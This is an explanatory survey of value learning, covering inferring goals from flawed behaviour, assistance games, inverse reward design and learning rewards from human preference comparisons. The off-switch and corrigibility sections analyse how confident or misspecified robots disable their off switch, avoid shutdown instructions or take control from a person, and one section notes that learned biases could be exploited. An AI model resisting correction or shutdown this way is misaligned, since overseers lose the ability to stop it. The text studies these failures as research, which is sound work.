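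The machine therefore needs a model of her mistakes to determine what to keep and what to change. Christiano wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", and he doubted that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. A principled answer to what the brain optimises might be reproductive success, which isn't what people want a machine to pursue for them.

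Christiano still considered goal inference a particularly promising approach to AI safety. He thought a simple error model could be about right for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### Learning the errors from data

Researchers could try to learn the planner from data instead of writing it down. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A machine that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. In a 2020 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Shah agreed with the host's summary that a machine has to work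 out how people are trying to do something in order to find out what they are trying to do.

Shah and colleagues accepted that learning needs assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but this assumption alone can't distinguish someone who pursues R well from someone who pursues −R as badly as possible. Each of their two algorithms therefore uses one more assumption.

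The first algorithm assumes that researchers know the person's rewards in some tasks. It trains a neural network, the planner, to predict the person's behaviour from those rewards. It then keeps the planner fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in the other tasks.

The second algorithm works without known rewards and assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

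The "people" in the experiment were programs moving through random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that gave a positive or negative reward. One program planned optimally and five had biases:

- The naive and sophisticated programs discounted hyperbolically, like Evans and colleagues' two planners.
- The myopic program saw only nearby rewards.
- The overconfident program underestimated the risk of slipping into a bad square.
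- The underconfident program overestimated that risk.

Each program also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. Every method had 8,000 demonstrations, and the first algorithm used 7,000 of them, with their rewards, to learn the planner. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the best possible reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward. The table averages their results for the six programs of each type.

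| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choices | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| First algorithm, with some known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Second algorithm, without known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes nearly optimal choices | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

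Both algorithms did better on average than either fixed assumption. Part of the gain came from not having to know in advance whether the choices were noisy. The clearest evidence that an algorithm learned a bias comes from the noisy naive program, for which the first algorithm scored 98.5% and the Boltzmann assumption 77.3%. The second algorithm scored only 75.8%, so assuming that the program was close to optimal did not reveal its weakness for nearby rewards. The first algorithm also failed in places, such as on the noisy overconfident program, where it scored 79.2% and the Boltzmann assumption 84.1%.

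Shah and colleagues conclude that using a neural network as the planner hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. This holds for the programs without noise, where the exact planner scored about 9 points higher than the learned ones, even though its assumption was wrong for five of the six programs. The exact planner did far worse on the noisy programs, so its advantage depends on knowing that the choices are not noisy.

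Shah and colleagues also tested the second algorithm without its initial training on an optimal agent. When the program was optimal, this version predicted the program's moves on new grids 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the full algorithm. But acting on the reward it inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible reward, compared with 88.5% for the full algorithm. As Christiano's argument would lead one to expect, the version that predicted behaviour better had learned almost nothing useful about the goal.

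The experiment gives little evidence about real people, who may plan one way at work and another with friends. It does show that a bias can be learned when researchers already know what someone wants in enough similar tasks. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* needs the same kind of information.

### People read each other's goals

The most natural objection to Armstrong and Mindermann is that people infer each other's aims all the time. An onlooker would see at once that Nora wants to win. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a model that infers goals from failed plans, so the objection applies to those too.

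Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem also applies to people, so people who agree about Nora must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought to be.

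The success of everyday mind-reading therefore shows that suitable assumptions exist and that people apply them without effort, but not that anyone can write them down for a machine. People also agree less in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

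Beliefs about other people also serve a different purpose here than in much of psychology. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats something as rational in order to predict it, with a stance that aims to find out what people want and satisfy it. An observer could predict Nora equally well with any row of the table, but only one row would be a good basis for helping her.

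### Supplying the assumptions

Many normative assumptions look harmless. Examples include Russell's minimal rationality, the assumption that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, and the extra assumptions in Shah and colleagues' two algorithms.

Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* prompted a debate about how many such assumptions a machine would need. One reader said that he had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argued that this was enough to reject the idea that he was anti-rational or wanted nothing. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd reward is easy to reject, but said that many others would remain. He thought that adding enough information to exclude them all amounts to writing the person's reward by hand.

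Suppose the observer assumes that Nora generally plays to win. This excludes the second row of the table, but it still allows an absurd reward for winning in most positions and for losing her queen in the positions where she does lose it. A perfect planner with that reward would make exactly the moves she makes, so the observer would conclude that she never makes a mistake. The observer could exclude this reward by requiring that her wants not mention particular positions, but that rule might also exclude her wish to offer a draw when an opponent is ill, if the observer describes that wish too narrowly.

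The reader answered that the remaining rewards might be harmless enough even if the assumptions were imperfect. Neither side had a proof. A few assumptions can be enough for a narrow task, such as a robot parking a car, but nobody knows how many would be enough for a person's values as a whole. Armstrong did not want to abandon IRL. He said in the same discussion that he had found an impossibility result and wanted to get around it by defining the assumptions in enough detail.

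### Asking people, and looking inside

The observer could also ask Nora, who might say she didn't see that her opponent could recapture. This is useful evidence, but what she would say is already part of her complete policy. A player who secretly wanted to lose could say the same. Her answer helps only if the observer assumes she is honest and understands her own motives. That assumption is often reasonable, although people's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions.

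Another source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and Bob is betting confidently. If she wants money, she may calculate from the cards that she will probably win, and match his bet. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she may conclude from his confidence that he has the better hand, and match his bet in order to lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but an observer who could see whether she was working from the cards or from Bob's behaviour could tell the two aims apart.

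This works only if the observer knows what each step in the calculation means, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a short program with labelled variables. Even complete knowledge of the program may not reveal what the agent values. In Armstrong's post, an agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it presses another button. The program is consistent with the switch forcing the agent to act against its wishes, freeing it from an unwelcome duty, or changing what it enjoys.

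When the observer knows how a person errs, the errors can help reveal what the person values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the choice doesn't reveal which is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But an observer who wrongly thought the optimist was rational would misread this choice.

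Knowledge of people's errors can also be used against them. A machine that has learned that Nora never checks whether her opponent can take back could warn her or set traps for her. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) reports work with Rebecca Gorman concluding that it is better for AI systems to learn people's preferences than their biases, however powerful or well aligned the systems are. But behaviour reflects both, so it is hard for a machine to learn one from it without the other.

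A machine that correctly separated values from errors could still act in ways people would object to. Suppose Nora wins 40% of her games and would win 90% if the machine chose her moves. If the inferred reward counts only wins, the machine should choose her moves for her. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, in their model, a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. They note that the model does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

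## Serving a person rather than only observing one: assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to give machines the right values.

The first problem is that a robot might come to want coffee for itself, which Russell had already ruled out in 2015. Giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the person's reward easily solves this.

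The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, but efficient behaviour can be a poor demonstration. Someone making coffee in a hurry doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate too long. A good teacher would explain these things. The robot might also ask what the steam button does, or make a bad first pot with some guidance. Standard IRL doesn't allow for any of this, because the person isn't trying to communicate and the robot only watches.

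### A game with one reward and two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe a game between a person and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Later researchers usually call it an assistance game. It extends an MDP in three ways:

- The person and the robot each have their own actions, and the next state depends on both.
- Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's. The parameter θ describes what the person wants.
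- The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a prior over its possible values.

Both players see the state and each other's actions. The game gives no separate reward for teaching or learning, but the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a better-informed robot will earn more reward for both. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues (2014) also had an assistant that inferred a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment and so could not represent this incentive to teach.

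A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. Finding the best pair is extremely hard in general when both players have private information. In an assistance game only θ is private, which makes the problem easier. A hypothetical coordinator could instruct both players before the person learns θ, giving the person a rule that specifies an action for every possible θ and telling the robot what to do. The coordinator sees only what the robot sees, and updates a probability distribution over θ after each of the person's actions.

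The coordinator's problem has a single decision-maker with incomplete information, so it is a partially observable MDP, the kind of model used for the hungry student and the food trucks. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

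The problem can still be very large, because each of the coordinator's choices includes a rule that gives the person an action for every possible value of θ. With ten possible values and three actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules to compare at every step.

### Paperclips and staples

Even when a robot expects expert behaviour, behaving like an expert may not be the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with an example. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two items in total. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

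Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 in value but shows the robot that both items matter about equally. The robot's output is then worth 4.10 more than the 90 staples would have been.

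The same comparison gives the point at which the person should switch. Making two staples leads to a total of 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each item, worth 51 whatever θ is. The two are equal when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446

By symmetry, the upper threshold is 51/92, or about 0.554. The person should make one of each whenever θ is between the two thresholds, while an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot's responses are still the best when the person uses this rule, so neither player could do better by changing only their own policy.

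The theorem shows that such games exist, but the benefit of teaching may be small. In this game, teaching raises the average total over all values of θ only from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes the outcome only near the middle of the range.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a demonstrator steered a robot around a grid. The robot inferred the reward with maximum-entropy IRL, then had to navigate on its own from a random starting point. The reward depended on either 3 or 10 features of position, and the researchers tested 500 random rewards in each case. The expert demonstrator maximised its own reward during the demonstration. The instructive one chose a path τ that maximised

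φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) lists the path's feature totals, φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect to see if θ were the true reward, and η sets the weight on teaching. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas.

The robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations, with both 3 and 10 features, and its estimate of the reward was more accurate. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. A robot that expects perfection can't distinguish between rewards with the same best path, and one that expects random behaviour learns nothing. However, the demonstrator was a program that knew the true reward and how the robot would interpret each path, and few people know either so precisely.

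### The off-switch game

Reaching for a robot's off switch also carries information about θ. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that has a plan but does not know its value to the person. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

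Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot should therefore leave its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

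The result depends on the person choosing for a reason. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5, so the robot should act at once.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whichever kind of plan it is, waiting is worth

0.5 × 10(1 − e) − 0.5 × 8e = 5 − 9e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 4/9, or about 44%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula instead of a fixed error rate, so mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they find that

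advantage of waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average sensitivity of the person's decision to the plan's value, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore most useful when the robot's uncertainty is high and the person's decisions depend on the plan's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the opposite example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler doesn't know, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

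In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing plans, especially when it had many to choose from.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to an engineer who writes a reward function by hand. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on lawns and paths and doesn't think about lava. A robot that optimizes her reward function as written may drive straight through any lava it encounters.

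Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that Alice chose a reward that worked well in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

Bayes' theorem then gives a distribution over true rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by running IRL as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces in training. Because the training environment had no lava, true rewards of −10, 0 and +10 for crossing lava explain her choice equally well, so the robot can infer that her reward function contains no information about lava.

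This knowledge alone does not protect the robot. If the three values are equally likely, their average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava to avoid a detour that reduces its reward by 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning. A robot that compares worst cases goes around the lava, because a possible loss of 10 from crossing is worse than a certain loss of 2 from the detour.

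In another test, two sensors that agreed during training disagreed about whether certain squares were targets. The literal robot followed the sensor that Alice's reward relied on and went to those squares, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on. But the cautious robot needs accurate information about how Alice chose her reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what it must know, including the set of rewards the designer chose from and how a robot behaves under the one she chose. If Alice had tested the robot on wet grass but its record of her tests left this out, it would avoid wet grass unnecessarily.

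### When deference fails

In the off-switch game, a robot that becomes more confident has less reason to wait. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −8, and only the robot's probability that the plan is good changes.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Error rate above which the robot should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 44% |
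| 90% | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0% |

At 99%, a penalty of just 0.1 for interrupting the person is enough for the robot to do better by acting at once. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch. It warns against building AI systems on machine-learning models that do not represent uncertainty.

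A robot with a misspecified model can become confident in a false conclusion about what a person wants and treat the person's attempt to stop it as another human error. If the robot's confidence is justified, though, it is reasonable to reply that a robot that is 99% sure will seldom do harm, and that one that really knows what someone wants doesn't need correcting.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a small programming error can have this effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The person recommends an action. In 10% of cases, however, the program has a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person recommends. When θ is 1, the true result is −50. This happens in 5% of all cases and lowers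 the average result by 2.5, which is more than the other 95% can add.

An instruction to shut down doesn't help. The robot is uncertain about θ but takes the faulty formula as given, so it treats the instruction as evidence about θ alone. Under that formula, neither value of θ makes shutting down worthwhile.

If programmers make the robot obey the shutdown instruction unconditionally, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty version of the robot will avoid the states in which the person can give the instruction, if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong.

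Safety researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. MIRI's *New paper* explains that Carey's four scenarios violate the four conditions for corrigibility that Soares and others proposed in 2015. Under these conditions, a machine should shut down when someone presses the button, should have no incentive to prevent the press or to press the button itself, and should build other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands. Carey would prefer these properties to depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on a correct prior and reward function.

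A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, but accepts that some are more fragile than others. This is true, but an off switch is for cases where something else has already gone wrong, so a switch that depends on the same reward function as everything else has a serious weakness.

The post itself examines three other assumptions: that the game happens only once, that the person is rational, and that feedback is free. Minor changes to these can also make the robot resist correction. But the post offers some hope that nearly corrigible behaviour may still prevent the worst outcomes. For example, suppose the robot is 99% sure a plan is worth +10, but the bad case is now −1,000 instead of −8. Acting at once is worth −0.1, while waiting is worth about 8.9 even if the person errs 5% of the time. The robot should therefore wait, provided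 it recognises that the plan could be disastrous.

Deference can also fail when the person is perfectly rational but cannot see everything the robot sees. Suppose a cleaning robot knows whether its tank contains a mild or strong product, and only the owner knows whether a guest has an allergy. The four combinations are equally likely, and the robot can't tell the owner which product it has.

| Product | Value without an allergic guest | Value with an allergic guest |
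|---|---|---|
| Mild | +5 | +3 |
| Strong | +5 | −8 |

If the robot always waits for permission, the owner stops it whenever the guest has an allergy, because the average of +3 and −8 is negative. This policy is worth 2.5. If the robot uses the mild product without asking and waits for permission only when it has the strong one, the owner can infer which product is in the tank, and the policy is worth 3.25. The best robot therefore acts without asking half the time. If it could tell the owner which product it had, always asking would also be worth 3.25.

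In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi takes a different approach to partially observed off-switch games. The agent has separate objectives for deferring, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth and having a low impact, and all of them outrank its task. Nayebi claims provable guarantees over multiple steps. With this design, the incentive to defer doesn't have to come from uncertainty about the person's reward, but engineers have to specify correctly what counts as deference or low impact.

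### Building houses in Minecraft

An assistant can also act while it is still learning. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and others, compares this with the two-stage approach of learning a reward and then optimising it. Suppose the household robot doesn't know whether its owner, who is on the phone, wants tea or coffee. A two-stage robot must guess or wait for an answer before it does anything. An assistant can boil the water, which both drinks need, and ask when she hangs up.

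To plan like this, an assistant has to consider every goal the person might have, and early experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a version of the video game Minecraft with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

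A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong. The shared reward also depended on what the simulated person did, which made it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It uses one neural network to predict the house, the person's next move, promising actions and their long-term value. It then plans with these predictions, using a search algorithm adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero.

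| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a realistic simulated person to train with. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models with the recordings. People building alone finished 80% of a house in ten minutes. A model trained to maximise reward with some randomness, an approximation of Boltzmann rationality, finished 99% in that time but predicted people's moves very poorly. A model that imitated the recordings predicted them much better but finished only 41%, probably because its errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning finished 75% and predicted moves well, so they used it to train the final assistant.

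Human participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. With its help, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. The assistant learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but all the goals were houses. The designers had a collection of houses to train on and a formula that scored every block. They did not test whether the assistant would let people switch it off. A network trained to score well in such a game might also represent the person's goal badly, or not at all, though AssistanceZero has a separate output for the predicted house, which researchers can inspect.

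### Reading a person who may be teaching

In the optimal solution to an assistance game, the robot knows how the person will act for each θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to act that way. The robot still needs assumptions about how people's wants lead to their actions, so the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised remains.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show what difference those assumptions make. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a half-built shape. To finish shape A, the next block must go on the side. To finish shape B, one block must go on the side and one on top, in either order. The robot initially gives A a probability of 0.25.

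A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes that someone building B will choose the side half the time. If it sees a block placed there, its probability for A becomes

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.40

This is still below one half, so the robot completes B. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot puts one on the side and again completes B. A person who wants A therefore cannot get it.

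A robot reasons differently if it expects the person to teach it. Someone who wants B can make this clear by choosing the top, so the robot concludes that someone who chooses the side wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which this reasoning reveals the goal in one step and gives an optimal solution without the usual heavy computation.

Critics worry about what happens when the person isn't teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot is still more responsive to people's actions, which gives them more control over the result. But while the new method is better than ordinary IRL for people who know how the robot will interpret their actions, it is worse for those who don't. If the person wants A 25% of the time and, when building B, chooses between the side and the top at random, the robot that expects teaching builds the wrong shape 37.5% of the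 time, compared with 25% for the ordinary IRL robot. With a person who does teach, the robot that expects teaching is never wrong, and the ordinary one is still wrong 25% of the time.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how two players could develop such an understanding through repeated play. In each round, the person has a new preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. The paper gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for this problem. Over time, the average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

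Agreeing on a code in advance makes learning much faster. According to the paper's bounds, cutting the shortfall below the 63% level to a tenth of its size takes roughly 100 times as many rounds with a code, compared with roughly 10,000 times as many without one.

The guarantee holds only if the person also follows an algorithm. In each round, the person computes a joint plan for both players and carries out their own part of it, changing the plan only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. Real people do not behave like this. The preferences must also be fixed before the game starts, so the guarantee does not cover an assistant that changes what people want.

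Even a willing teacher may not know θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a 2019 paper, studies people who learn what they like only by trying it, as Russell would have to try durian to find out whether he likes it. The robot then has to track both the person's preferences and their beliefs about those preferences. According to *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a retrospective by the paper's first author, the robot can help only if the person's choices reveal enough about which option is best.

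In the companion post, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, the same researcher concludes that assistance games never gained much traction because they were too hard to apply to large models and the theory was not very fruitful. This is one researcher's judgement, but the Minecraft study is only a partial counterexample because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model.

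They do suggest how someone could. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The user's and the assistant's chat messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of the task that the user can see but the assistant can't. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to deceive the user because the judge would know the real task. But both the user and the judge would be models, so the assistant would learn to serve people only as well as those models represent them.

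## Why preference comparisons replaced demonstrations

In an assistance game, the person can demonstrate, correct or give instructions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) limited the person to watching two short clips of the machine's behaviour and saying which is better. They note that their method can be seen as an assistance game in which the person may only state preferences. The approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard stage in training language models.

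### From two clips to a policy

The reward model is a neural network that predicts a reward for each moment of behaviour. Adding up these rewards over a clip gives the clip's score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(score 1) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

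Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a score of 2 and clip 2 a score of 1. It predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability 0.73. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so it is 0.31 if they choose clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2. Training reduces the total loss over all the answers, which tends to raise the scores of clips people chose and lower the scores of those they rejected. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and training excludes pairs the person could not compare.

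Under the plain formula, people almost never err when the scores are far apart. With a difference of 5, the chance of a wrong answer is 0.7%. Christiano and colleagues thought people make some mistakes at a constant rate however easy the question is, so they assumed that 10% of answers are random. That raises the chance of a wrong answer to 5.6%.

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
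2. A program picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.

Riad Akrour and colleagues had published methods of this kind from 2011, and Aaron Wilson and colleagues in 2012. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's group worked on small problems, including control tasks with four degrees of freedom, and assumed a reward linear in hand-written features. Wilson's group tested its method on answers drawn from its own statistical model instead of from people. Akrour's group also compared whole trajectories, while Christiano and colleagues used short clips, which let them collect about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than 10 times as much human time.

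### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The 2017 experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For most of them, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, taking 3 to 5 seconds per pair. The learner never saw the true reward. The researchers used it to score the results and to generate synthetic answers, which always favoured the clip with more true reward.

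| Tasks | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 per task | Typically only slightly less effective than synthetic answers, which nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Enduro, a driving game | 5,500 | Better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the true reward |
| Q*bert | 5,500 | Never completed the first level |
| The other five Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but often short of training on the true reward |

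In Enduro, people gave the car credit for any progress towards passing another car. This shaped the reward and made the game easier to learn. On the robot tasks, training on 1,400 synthetic answers produced slightly better results than training on the true reward, perhaps for a similar reason.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. There was no true reward to compare these results with, so the researchers, who had also given the feedback, judged them from video. This evidence is informal, although a backflip is easy to recognise.

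The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the reward model learned only from situations that the early policy reached. As a result, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

### Atari with demonstrations as well

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used both demonstrations and preference comparisons on nine games. The agent first imitated an expert's recorded games, then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic. In one version, a program added comparisons that always ranked a clip of the expert above a clip of the agent from before it trained on the reward model.

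Combining demonstrations with about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and outperformed humans at Pong and Enduro. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress, because an agent exploring at random rarely does anything worth preferring. In Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly, demonstrations made the results worse.

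Human comparisons were clearly worse than synthetic ones in three games. To encourage exploration, the annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the resulting reward model led the agent to repeat fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalised the character's death, although dying does not lower the game's score.

### How well the reasons hold up

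The backflip is good evidence that people can judge behaviour they could not demonstrate, since nobody can easily show a one-legged robot how to move its joints. But they can judge only what they see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from the robot tasks because torques don't show up in a video, and they suspected that human feedback worked badly on Q*bert because short clips are confusing. In Soares's example of the friend in hiding, a person comparing two reassuring reports couldn't tell which friend was safe.

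Comparisons also simplify the calculation. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, a clip lasted 25 steps and the agent had 18 actions at each step, so there were more than 10³¹ possible sequences. Maximum-entropy IRL has to compute or estimate a sum over all these sequences. The denominator of the Bradley–Terry formula has only two terms, one for each clip being compared. Fitting the reward model therefore requires neither transition probabilities nor an optimal policy for each candidate reward.

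This advantage is smaller than it looks. The policy still has to learn from an enormous amount of simulated experience, and the reward model needs new comparisons as the policy changes. *Guided Cost Learning* had also shown that IRL could use sampling to avoid computing the full sum.

Comparisons also have the advantage of covering the states that the learner itself reaches, as DAgger's corrections do. The person comparing only has to judge which of two attempts is better, without having to know the right action in those states as DAgger's expert does.

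Researchers also hoped to surpass the demonstrator. Ibarz and colleagues argue that imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance. That is fair for imitation, but IRL could in principle infer what someone was attempting and do it better. The Stanford helicopter flew better than its pilot after inferring his intended path.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, another way to surpass a demonstrator. T-REX starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model that scores higher-ranked demonstrations more highly, and then trains a policy on that reward. The policy often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration. The reward is meant to explain why some demonstrations are better than others, rather than to make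 them nearly optimal as in ordinary IRL.

Suppose three demonstrations of a walking robot cover 1, 2 and 3 metres, ranked from worst to best. A reward that keeps rising with distance fits the ranking, and a policy trained on it may cover 6 metres. But a reward that rises up to 3 metres and then falls fits equally well. The ranking doesn't determine the reward beyond 3 metres, so T-REX depends on the reward network extrapolating correctly.

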